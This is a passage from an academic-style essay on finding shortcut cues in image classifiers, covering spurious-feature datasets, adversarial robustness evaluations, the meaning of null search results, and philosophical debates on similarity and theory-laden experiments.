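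A cue-only photograph doesn't show which part of the scene matters. Many of the photographs that ranked highest for the hummingbird component showed red flowers rather than feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers. The description "bird feeder" was therefore too narrow, and the training photographs alone might never have shown that.

### What cue-only photographs can measure

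Neuhaus and colleagues turned the test into a public dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 cues. A classifier's score is its average AUC for telling photographs of a class, such as hummingbirds, from the cue-only photographs. The robust classifier scored 0.630, though its low general accuracy may partly explain the low score. ConvNeXt-L, an ordinary network, scored 0.803. A version first trained on a larger collection, in which some of the cues are classes of their own, scored 0.910.

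These scores are useful for comparing classifiers, but they don't show how often a feeder causes a mistake, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified it. Hosseini and colleagues tested the same 100 classes but avoided this selection by ranking photographs with an object detector. However, choosing the strongest cue for each class probably exaggerates the effect. The table gives the share of unedited photographs in which a model reported the object.

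| Model and cue | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, strongest cue for each of 100 classes | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Plumb and colleagues' classifier, people as a cue for tennis rackets | 86.6% | 41.2% | about 0.5% | 0% |

In the second row, the classifier almost never reported a racket just because people were present, but it missed most rackets that appeared without people. A cue can strongly affect an answer without being enough to produce it. So if cue-only photographs leave the answer unchanged, the tester still has to compare photographs of the object with and without the cue.

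### Sorting photographs by their cues

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) made that comparison across ImageNet in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They took the five internal features that contributed most to each class, giving 5,000 class-feature pairs. An earlier project had labelled the pairs for 232 classes, and crowd workers labelled the rest. The workers looked at photographs, heat maps and versions of the photographs altered to strengthen the feature, then decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the researchers counted the pair as spurious. They found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes.

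In a second study, workers checked whether each feature's heat maps picked out the same thing across the fifth of the class's photographs that activated it most. This held for 95.3% of the pairs. The researchers then gave each photograph x a "spuriosity" score, the average over the spurious features i of

(rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where rᵢ(x) is how strongly x activates the feature, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation for the class. An otter in rippling water scores high, and an otter on land scores low.

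All 89 classifiers tested did worse on the ten lowest-scoring test photographs in each class than on the ten highest-scoring ones, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The classes with large gaps tended to be the same across classifiers, with an average correlation of 0.69. This suggests that the cues come mainly from the training data.

When the researchers retrained only the last layer of five classifiers on 100 low-scoring photographs per class, the gap fell below five points, and overall accuracy fell by one to three points. Training on random photographs didn't close the gap. The earlier layers had therefore already captured enough to recognise most of these objects, which counts against the explanation that photographs without the cue are harder for some other reason.

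In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the cue was present. The largest drop was 54.2 points, for "car wheel", where the cue is the body of a car. A classifier that answers "car" for such a picture is not really making a mistake. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-scoring photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-scoring ones. A tester who had predicted only that the cue would change accuracy would have counted "car wheel" as a success, whereas a prediction that the cue would raise accuracy would have failed and exposed the problem with the labels.

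The two studies also show how much a list of cues depends on the method. Wang and colleagues found more spurious features, partly because their criteria were looser, but they missed the bird feeder, the graffiti and the eucalyptus. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their own method to Wang's classifier, with the looser criteria and the same limit of five features per class, they found more spurious features than Wang's team had. Both methods favour cues in a specific part of the image over image-wide ones, such as the contrast of an X-ray.

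### Signal, noise and artefacts

Unlike feeders and water, the faint patterns that norm-ball searches find are hard to name even once somebody has seen them. The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless showed that these patterns can help to classify real images. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether science should rely on them. He argues that researchers had wrongly assumed the patterns must be either signal or noise, when some might be artefacts.

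An artefact is a regular effect of the instrument or the processing rather than a property of the thing under study. Lens flare in a photograph helps predict roughly where the light source is, but the scene contains no string of glowing discs. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes he saw predicted the forest perfectly, but they came from his visual cortex.

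Artefacts mislead people who don't know where they come from. Someone who has never heard of the Doppler effect might conclude that a train's horn starts producing a lower note as the train passes. Weather forecasters, who understand the effect, use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

But a pattern can be real even if people can't perceive it. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cells, while most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to another bird, and a biologist who ignored the extra colours might not understand the mating display. Buckner suggests that neural networks may similarly detect real patterns in proteins that people find inscrutable. He concludes that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce before they trust or discard such patterns.

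### Green, grue and rival descriptions

Buckner connects this problem to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two predict different colours after t. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since "green" can be defined that way too. If "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have always used it.

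The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave us some reason to trust our sense of which things are alike, since noticing green things helped our ancestors survive. A pattern that only a neural network detects has no such support. However, Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon this inborn sense of similarity wherever another classification worked better. Buckner therefore thinks a pattern's strangeness does not prove that it is useless to science.

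A tester who describes a group of changes faces a version of this puzzle, because any finite set of examples fits more than one description. A photograph of a red flower can separate "bird feeder" from "red, flower-like shapes", but no photograph available today can separate "bird feeder" from "bird feeder until next year, and teapot after that". We reject the latter because it seems contrived.

### Whether the choice is exhaustive

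Buckner proposes sorting the patterns into types and finding out which network designs produce each one. He also recommends triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data and giving more credit to patterns that keep appearing. Li and colleagues later did something similar and found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels. This makes it more likely that the patterns are artefacts of one kind of training, but it isn't proof, because a real pattern may be detectable only by some observers, as with the fourth colour that birds see and most humans can't.

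Nakkiran produced perturbations that fooled one classifier but contained almost nothing that helped to classify real images, so they were neither real patterns nor useful artefacts. The first step in Buckner's scheme can set such perturbations aside, because it separates patterns that predict from patterns that don't.

Shortcuts are a bigger problem for the scheme. The lettering on an X-ray is a real property of the film, and many different networks would learn it from the same data, so it would pass triangulation. Similarly, the cues that Wang and colleagues studied affected all 89 of their classifiers. Agreement between networks suggests that a pattern isn't a quirk of one of them, but not that the pattern is related to the disease.

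Buckner's other suggestion, to ask what happens when somebody intervenes on the pattern, is more helpful here. Migraine medication would remove the jagged shapes but leave the forest unchanged. Similarly, replacing the letter on an X-ray changes the classifier's answer but not the patient's lungs.

He concedes that whether something counts as an artefact can depend on the purpose. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves together, the result overshoots at the jump. In a heart recording, the overshoot may help to time the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous. For someone auditing a deployed model, however, a pattern that changes the model's answers is a cue whether or not it counts as an artefact.

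### When nobody can describe the pattern

The third step of the procedure relies on human concepts, and there may be no concept that fits. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a network that succeeds by using features for which nobody has a concept. "Hans" refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. Boge worries about the reverse case, in which the network has found something real that we can't understand. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) concludes that our ability to identify concepts inside networks is severely limited.

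Both ImageNet studies excluded most patterns of this kind before anyone looked at a picture. They used adversarially trained classifiers because people can interpret their features more easily. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, an ordinary classifier would have produced only meaningless noise at the visualisation stage. Because of this choice, their 322 features are cues that a person could recognise.

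A tester can still establish a good deal about a pattern without a name, as long as a program can measure it. Each component in that study gives a number for any image, whatever people call it. The tester can check on new, unedited images whether the model's answers follow this number. It is also possible to remove the component's influence. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score:

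new score = old score − the sum of max(αₗ(x), 0) over the spurious components l.

The robust classifier's score on Spurious ImageNet rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. People had chosen which components to remove, but the calculation would work equally well for a component that nobody could describe.

The tester could measure an unnamed pattern in X-rays of healthy patients from several hospitals. If its strength differs sharply between hospitals whose patients are otherwise similar, it probably reflects where the X-ray was taken. The hospitals would then have good reason to distrust a model that relies on it, even though they couldn't tell a radiologist what to look for. If the pattern were equally strong at every hospital, the tester wouldn't know whether it was an early sign of disease or a shortcut that all the hospitals share.

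## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a team searches an X-ray classifier for shortcuts and confirms none. With an ordinary classifier, a norm-ball search nearly always finds input changes that alter some answers. The team has therefore usually found such changes, but none led to a cue that it could describe and confirm on new films.

When a search finds nothing, the classifier may still use a shortcut. The search may have missed a cue that it could have changed, or its perturbation set may not have included the cue. Power is the chance that a search finds a cue its perturbation set can express. Reach is the share of the cues a model might be using that the set can express.

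Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search over rotations and shifts found far fewer errors than a full grid search over the same settings, so a better search method would help there. It wouldn't help if the search used an image generator trained on chest X-rays cropped to the lungs. However long that search runs, the generator can't alter a hospital's lettering, because the lettering was cropped out of its training images.

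### Searches that failed without anyone noticing

Much of what researchers know about the power of such searches comes from work on defences against adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them seemed strong because they blocked the gradients that usually guide a search. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the developers' limits on perturbation size.

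A defence can block the gradient in three ways:

- It can include a step that isn't smooth. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero.
- It can include a random step, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the next.
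- It can run a very long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

To get past a step that isn't smooth, Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as usual but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. To handle randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random choices. The table shows accuracy under the developers' own attacks and under the new ones, all with an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255.

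| Defence | Developers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generator | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under attack, so the encoding had made the model weaker while making it look much stronger.

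In the developers' results, images made to fool a different network lowered the second model's accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access to the model lowered it only to 80%. An attack with more information should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. The others are that a single gradient step beats many small ones, that random guessing succeeds where the gradient search fails, that allowing larger changes doesn't help the attack, and that even unlimited changes leave some answers unchanged. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later objected that researchers were treating the list as a sufficient test anyway.

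Better tools followed, including AutoAttack, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposed six measurements that automatically detect when a gradient search has gone wrong. But no fixed set of attacks suits every model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that kept 32.32% accuracy under its developers' attack, 8.16% under an improved version of projected gradient descent, and 0.71% under a third attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend designing adaptive attacks for each defence after studying how it works.

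Someone looking for shortcuts could have the same problem with a model that has no defence. A classifier that rounds or compresses its input first can block the gradient even if nobody intended it to.

### What a proof adds

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes two ways to measure robustness. An attack gives an upper bound, since a stronger one might succeed on more images, while a proof gives a lower bound. If a proof covers 40% of the test images and the best attack leaves 60% correctly classified, the true share of robust images is between 40% and 60%.

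For the images it covers, such a proof, or certificate, shows that no search, however powerful, could find a change in the set that alters the model's answer. However, Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified models were still less robust than adversarially trained ones.

A certificate that no allowed change alters a model's answer does not extend the search beyond those changes. Suppose a version of the invented X-ray classifier ignores the lungs and scores a film as 3 × marker. Every film scores 3 or −3, and an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.05 moves the score by at most 0.15. We can therefore prove that no such change alters an answer, even though the classifier relies entirely on the hospital's lettering. The guaranteed answer can also be wrong, as it was for many altered digits with the certified MNIST model.

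### Planting something to find

Where no proof is available, a tester can estimate power by hiding something in the model and checking whether the search finds it. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for published defences, planting a successful perturbation near each test image:

1. Make many altered versions of the image, some well inside the norm ball and some on its boundary.
2. Keep the network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to tell the boundary versions from the inner ones.
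3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. Each boundary version is then a permitted change that flips the answer, so the search has something to find. Skip the image if the groups don't separate.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, and compare its success rate with that of random guessing.

An attack passed the test if it found the planted perturbation at least 95% of the time. The developers' own attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. One attack found the perturbation only 4% of the time, because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack succeeded every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

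The other two attacks passed the check although both evaluations were flawed. For one defence, the planted perturbations were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. For the other, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The check couldn't reveal this because the new classifier's answer is always correct. Passing such a check is therefore only modest evidence of high power, although failing it is good evidence of low power.

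A search for shortcuts also depends on people, who have to notice and describe what changed. In the eye audit by Lang and colleagues, the panel reviewed only some of the candidate cues in detail, so it could have missed a shortcut. To test the whole procedure, a tester needs to plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether any stage misses it.

### Ten strengths of one shortcut

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut at ten strengths for classifiers that detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They chose which films to include so as to create a false link between effusion and the viewing angle, meaning whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. At the weakest level, 9.9% of front-to-back films and 17.9% of back-to-front films showed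 effusion, so a small link remained. At the strongest, the figures were 0.6% and 81.0%.

They trained classifiers at each level, then used an image generator to redraw every test film from the other angle. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% at the weakest level to 47% at the strongest. Flipping the films, shifting them slightly or altering their colours had about the same effect at every level. Flaws in the generator might explain some of the 11%, but probably not the rise, because the same generator redrew the films at every level.

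On real films, the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. It fell as the link grew stronger, but a developer with only one classifier would have had nothing to compare it with. Even 0.72 would not have looked alarming, since the team that first published this X-ray collection had reported 0.736 for effusion.

The test is much better at detecting a strong shortcut than a weak one. In a second experiment with three of the levels, Xing and colleagues found change rates of 7%, 25% and 59%. A tester with a warning threshold of 20% would have caught the two stronger shortcuts and missed the weakest. A single figure for power is therefore an average over the shortcut strengths the tester chose to plant.

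The researchers also told the generator which property to change, so their procedure is a targeted test of how well they can detect reliance on the viewing angle once somebody has thought of it. To test an open search more fairly, colleagues could plant various shortcuts without telling the people who run it. That would give a better estimate of power, but it wouldn't measure reach, because the colleagues can plant only shortcuts they think of, and the search may be able to express a very different share of those than of real ones.

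### How much a null should change the tester's mind

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the classifier uses a hidden shortcut. Let r be the search's reach, treated here as the chance that its perturbation set can express that shortcut, and let q be its power. Assume that the search never reports a shortcut that isn't there. It then finds an existing shortcut with probability rq, and Bayes' rule gives

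P(shortcut, given a null) = p(1 − rq) / (1 − prq).

Suppose p is 0.5, reach is 0.6 and power is 0.7. Out of 1,000 such classifiers, 500 have a hidden shortcut, and the search finds 210 of them. That leaves 790 nulls, of which 290 come from classifiers with a shortcut. A null therefore lowers the probability of a hidden shortcut from 0.5 to 0.37. The table shows how the result depends on reach and power.

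| Reach | Power | Probability of a shortcut after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |

With a reach of 0.6, even a perfect search leaves a probability of 0.29, so more computing cannot lower it below that. Raising reach to 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.27 without any increase in power.

The estimate of power is better supported than the estimate of reach. A tester could get the power of 0.7 from an experiment in which the search found 14 of 20 planted shortcuts, though with so small a sample the true power could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.88. No experiment in the example measures reach, so the 0.6 is a judgement. Measuring it would take a representative sample of the cues a model might be using, including those nobody has thought of. A tester who can say only that reach lies between 0.2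 and 0.9 should report a range of 0.27 to 0.46.

### When several nulls add up

Suppose a search finds nothing, and repeating the same search also finds nothing. If each run has an independent 70% chance of finding a shortcut it can express, the second null result lowers the probability that the model uses a shortcut from 0.37 to 0.31. If the first run failed because of a blocked gradient, the second will fail for the same reason, and the probability stays at 0.37. A different search can lower the probability more, even if it is narrower. Suppose the second search can express only 30% of the possible cues, none of which the first search could express. If it also has a 70% chance of finding a shortcut it can express, a null result lowers the probability from 0.37 to 0.27.

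*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) gives a general account of why some repetitions count for more than others. One of its examples begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected something peculiar to that plant, so he tried other pollens. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and their movement ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. The experiments were far from independent, since they were alike in most respects and a fault in one could easily have affected the others. They counted because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. By the early twentieth century, the best remaining explanation was that unseen movements within the liquid were pushing the particles.

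On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support if we would expect the same result again under the favoured hypothesis but a different one under a surviving rival. When repeated searches find nothing, the favoured hypothesis is that the classifier uses no shortcut. After an ℓ∞ search finds nothing, one rival is that the classifier uses a faint pattern that the search missed because the gradient was blocked. A search that needs no gradient could reveal that pattern. Another rival is that the classifier uses the lettering, which a search over letter-sized patches could reveal. Ten more ℓ∞ runs would not count against this second rival. But Schupbach's conditions describe a nearly decisive test, and a search with a power of 0.7 only weakens a rival.

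Counting how many searches agree can mislead. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, point out that scientific models may agree only because they share an unexamined assumption. For example, three searches that use generators trained on the same cropped X-rays would all miss the lettering. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make a similar point about methods for explaining AI models, which can all agree and all be wrong. They ask that each method first give consistent results by itself. This isn't enough when a search finds nothing, because a search too weak to find anything also gives consistent results. It is more useful to plant known shortcuts and check whether the search finds them.

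In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but rejects it for many cases in which scientific models agree. For example, two climate models might represent clouds in incompatible ways yet both predict strong warming. Real warming would explain their agreement only if both models were adequate, and not by luck. If the treatment of clouds matters, at most one model can be adequate. If it doesn't matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so its agreement rules nothing out. The account fails in both cases, so it fails even when we don't know which one holds.

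Harris compares this with questioning people about a murder. In one room, at most one person saw it. If everyone there names the same suspect without colluding, the detective should become more confident, even though they can't all have seen it. In another room, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. Questioning a second person there adds no information, much like rerunning a search with a blocked gradient.

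I think combining perturbation searches is usually more like Brown's experiments than like the climate models. The searches act on the actual classifier, and two can work properly while covering different changes. The objection is stronger when the searches rely on generators with conflicting assumptions about patients, such as whether fluid in the lungs should come with an enlarged heart, though even then an unrealistic film can expose a cue.

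Harris's own suggestion is that agreement among models might raise our confidence because having more models makes it more likely that at least one is adequate. But this depends on how well the models sample the range of plausible ones. That condition is harder to satisfy for searches, because the corresponding range is every cue the classifier might use, and nobody has a list of those. Combining searches can cover more of this range, but the tester still has to estimate how much.

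### Reporting a null

Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make claims that others can test, stating the limit on perturbation size and what the attacker knows about the model. Someone who reports finding nothing should also give the results for planted shortcuts and name some cues the search could not have found. A report on a hypothetical audit might read: "We searched 1,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, allowing any change to one letter-sized patch, and confirmed no shortcut. The same procedure found 14 of 20 shortcuts that colleagues had secretly planted in retrained copies of the classifier. It could not have found cues spread across the whole film, such as contrast."

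## Whether search escapes the tester's assumptions

A team that finds no shortcut can list some cues its search could not have found, but only cues that somebody has thought of. Automating the search was meant to reduce this dependence on what people think of. Philosophers disagree about how far any experiment can reduce it, and part of the disagreement is about what justifies trusting a result.

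### Trusting a record or an explanation

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. We can trust a thermometer with a good record even if we don't know how it works. Explanationism also requires us to know why the process works. A reliabilist would judge an X-ray classifier by its accuracy, while an explanationist would also ask which features it uses and how they relate to disease.

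Machine learning has its own theory of reliability, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024), in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out for philosophers. Suppose developers draw N test films at random and keep them out of training. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

P(measured and true accuracy differ by δ or more) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²).

With 10,000 films, the chance that the estimate is off by two percentage points or more is below 1 in 1,000. This holds only for films from the same source as the test films. A classifier that reads only a hospital's lettering can be reliable at that hospital and unreliable elsewhere, so a reliabilist has to decide which conditions count.

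In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago and reads the right time. The belief is true, but few people would call it knowledge, because the same glance a minute earlier would have given the wrong time. Many philosophers therefore hold that a method gives us knowledge only if it would also have been right in similar cases. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, compares this condition with the requirement that a trustworthy classifier keep its answer on similar inputs. Grote and colleagues report that the philosopher Stefan Buijsman asks for reliability over a local range of circumstances, set by a measure of similarity.

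We know which similar cases to try with the clock because we know its hands should move. A tester who doesn't know that a classifier reads lettering has no particular reason to try a film with different lettering. Choosing the conditions requires some view of what the model depends on, and reliabilism was attractive because it seemed not to require such knowledge.

One response, called computational reliabilism, is to combine formal checks and benchmarks, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues object that the last two presuppose a field that already knows how to use such models, while in medicine and criminal justice the models are unsettling existing standards. The account may therefore assume some of the justification it was meant to provide.

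A more immediate problem for explanationism is that nobody can yet explain most large networks. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that we trust instruments such as simulations because we can assess the procedure inside them, and that neural networks are too opaque for us to do this. Duede concludes that we need a broader concept of reliability. Grote and colleagues point out that Duede doesn't say what this would look like, apart from better tools for interpreting models.

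A perturbation search tests a model under many conditions that nobody picked individually, and the cues it finds may explain some of the model's answers. But the tester still has to choose the set of perturbations to search.

### The case against any escape

A tester who uses a norm ball relies on an idea of plain similarity that Nelson Goodman attacked in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). The tester might deny having made any hypothesis about features, because the program only tries inputs similar to the original.

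If we try to measure similarity neutrally, by counting the properties that two things share, every pair comes out equally similar. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so being red means belonging to the class of red things. In a world of n things, any two of them are both members of exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

In a world of three X-rays, film A shows disease and carries a hospital's lettering, film B shows disease without the lettering, and film C has the lettering but shows healthy lungs. A and B share two classes, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, and A and C also share two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, so we can't tell by counting shared classes whether A is more like B or C. A radiologist would say B, while a clerk sorting the films by hospital would say C.

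Goodman argues that counting only the important properties doesn't settle how alike two things are, because importance changes with the situation. Two glasses of colourless liquid look more alike than either does to a glass of red liquid. But if one colourless liquid is water, the other is hydrochloric acid, and the red liquid is water with a drop of dye, a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together. Similarly, Goodman argues that we need at least a partial theory of which differences matter to tell whether one experiment repeats another. A search depends on the same kind of judgement about which differences matter whenever it treats an altered film as the same case as the original.

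Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, make the choice explicit in their definition of robustness. A target T is robust to changes in a modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where do(M = m) means that somebody sets M to the value m, d measures how much the target changes as a result, α is the change we are willing to tolerate, and D is the set of interventions under consideration. In a perturbation search, T is the model's answer, M is the input and D is the perturbation set. If the tester wants the same label every time, α is zero. A claim that a model is robust has no definite meaning until somebody specifies D, and Freiesleben and Grote leave that to the user, who has to ask which changes might occur and which would be worst.

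Goodman's critics reply that similarity is perfectly respectable once we fix the context. The psychologist Amos Tversky, for example, scored the similarity of two things with feature sets A and B as

p · f(A and B) − q · f(A but not B) − r · f(B but not A),

where f weighs a set of features by how much they stand out, and p, q and r set how much the shared and unshared features count. Formulas like this predict people's judgements fairly well, so Goodman was too quick to call similarity a quack. But the formula needs a list of features and their weights. A tester who adopted it to define a perturbation set would have to supply both, which is what Goodman's argument would lead us to expect.

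The argument shows that every perturbation set reflects an assumption about what matters, but not that a search can find only what the tester assumed. A tester can assume that certain changes are harmless without assuming which cues the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues assumed that small changes are harmless, and their search still found patterns that nobody had described.

### Experiments without a theory to test

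Philosophers of science have found a similar gap in the history of experiments. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, describes experiments that no specific theory drives. Scientists typically turn to them when they lack a theory of what they are studying, or even settled concepts for it. Elliott (2007) applies the idea to nanotechnology. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, connects it to "wide" instruments, such as a device that records the activity of thousands of genes at once. These instruments can make exploring more efficient than testing one hypothesis at a time. A classifier's gradient is also a wide instrument, since a single computation estimates the effect of every pixel.

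Exploration still requires background knowledge. Karaca (2012), in *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation*, discusses experiments from 1967 to 1973 in which physicists in California fired electrons at protons. The physicists relied on established theories of particle physics, but Karaca classes the experiments as exploratory because no theory under test drove them. They led to the discovery of scaling, a regularity in how the electrons scattered that suggested point-like particles inside the proton, and this was a decisive step towards the modern theory of the strong nuclear force. An experiment can therefore be theory-laden in the weak sense, meaning that it depends on background theories, without being theory-driven.

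DeGrave and colleagues swapped the marker because they already suspected it was a cue. If they had instead let a program change any letter-sized patch of the film, they would still have assumed that the cue fits into a patch and that changing a patch doesn't remove the signs of disease. But they wouldn't have had to pick a mark in advance, and if the program had kept choosing patches in one corner of the film, they could have found a cue they had never suspected.

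A perturbation set makes a search possible but hides whatever lies outside it, as data selection does at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Detectors there record up to a billion collisions per second. Boge and de Regt explain in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that a filtering system reduces about a petabyte of data per second to a few hundred megabytes, less than a millionth of the original. In *A case study in experimental exploration*, Karaca (2017) studied how one of the experiments, ATLAS, selects its data. The selection depends on theoretical models, and Karaca argues that this dependence is essential to the exploration. Physicists couldn't store everything, and without theory they would have no basis for deciding what to keep. But if a new particle left traces that the filter discards, nobody would see them.

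Theory can also re-enter when people judge the results. *Theory-laden experimentation* (2013) argues that scientists' theories can drive their judgements about which data are reliable. Something like this may have happened in the eye audit, where an expert chose which changes to review partly by how physiologically plausible they looked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* argues that it is hard to see what harm assumptions do to a result if they are correct, and that without any assumptions a number in a notebook couldn't even count as a patient's temperature. This argument works well for assumptions that somebody can check, such as that a rotated dog is still a dog. It is less reassuring when the assumption is that an unknown cue lies within a particular set.

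Richard Burian describes a partial remedy in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*. Several disciplines that find independent ways to study the same thing can correct biases from their own commitments. A radiographer, a statistician and an engineer would probably choose different perturbation sets for the same classifier, and the radiographer might be the only one to include the lettering.

### Whether a weaker assumption is a better one

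People who think search partly escapes the tester's assumptions argue from logic. Suppose a search can express 1,000 cues, including the lettering. If the model uses the lettering, it uses at least one of the 1,000, but it could use another cue in the set without using the lettering. The claim that the model uses some cue in the set is therefore weaker than the claim that it uses the lettering, and at least as probable.

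This comparison works only if the set contains the named cue. An ℓ∞ ball contains many more changes than a marker swap does, but it doesn't contain the swap. Suppose a tester sees a 30% chance that a classifier relies on lettering and a 20% chance that it relies on some faint pattern within the ball. The targeted test is then more likely to find a cue the classifier uses, even though it tries only one change, so searching a larger set doesn't always mean assuming less.

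Enlarging a set of changes keeps any cue that was already in it, but also strengthens the assumption that none of the changes alters the correct answer. That assumption might be true of the small set but not of the larger one. The table gives invented probabilities for three sets, each contained in the next.

| Permitted changes | Chance that the set can express the cue | Chance that every change preserves the correct answer |
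|---|---|---|
| Swap the marker | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Alter any one letter-sized patch | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Alter anything | 1 | 0 |

The patch search is more likely to reach the cue, but one of its patches might cover a small tumour. The tester can reduce this risk by checking the correct answer for the changes the search returns, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. The tester can't do this for a cue outside the set, because the search returns nothing to check.

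The tester's assumptions therefore matter much more when the search finds nothing than when it finds a cue. If the tester confirms a cue on unedited films, the discovery doesn't depend on having been right about where to look. But when the search finds nothing, the conclusion that the model has no shortcut depends heavily on having looked in the right place.

### Allowing every change

A tester who allows every possible change, to avoid choosing a set, will certainly include the cue. But the search will then succeed whether or not the classifier uses a shortcut, because any classifier that gives at least two different answers will change its answer for some input. Freiesleben and Grote point out that if no intervention on the modifier affected the target, the modifier wouldn't be a cause of it. A classifier that passed the unlimited test would therefore be ignoring its input. They also argue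 that universal domains generally make little sense, because a model's performance always drops under some conditions of use.

The tester could instead allow every change that preserves the correct answer. Identifying those changes perfectly is as hard as solving the task, by a result that Tramèr and colleagues proved for measures of distance (Lemma 4). Even if the tester could do this, the search would count every ordinary mistake as a success, so a classifier that misread a single blurry film would fail whether or not it used a shortcut.

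Hornischer shows that requiring robustness everywhere causes problems even when the allowed changes are small. Because brightness runs from 0 to 255, a photograph of a dog can always be blended into a photograph of a frog in 32 steps, with no value changing by more than 8 in any step. If a classifier kept its answer under every change of up to 8/255 at every image along the way, it would give each image the same label as the one before, and a classifier that labeled the first image "dog" would also label the frog "dog". Any classifier that can tell the two animals apart must therefore switch labels somewhere on the path, and a search that starts there will succeed even against a perfect classifier. Hornischer's version of the argument assumes that the images in between count as realistic inputs.

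Hornischer then proves a more general result that doesn't depend on how we measure similarity. It uses four principles that each look reasonable:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is an input on which it robustly fails to show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, we can also trust that a slight change won't trick the model into it.

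Together, the principles imply that trustworthy behaviour can have no borderline cases. A model must show the behaviour on all of the inputs relevantly similar to a given input, or on none of them. A classifier whose categories shade into each other can't reasonably be expected to meet this condition, so we have to give up one of the principles or accept that very little behaviour is trustworthy.

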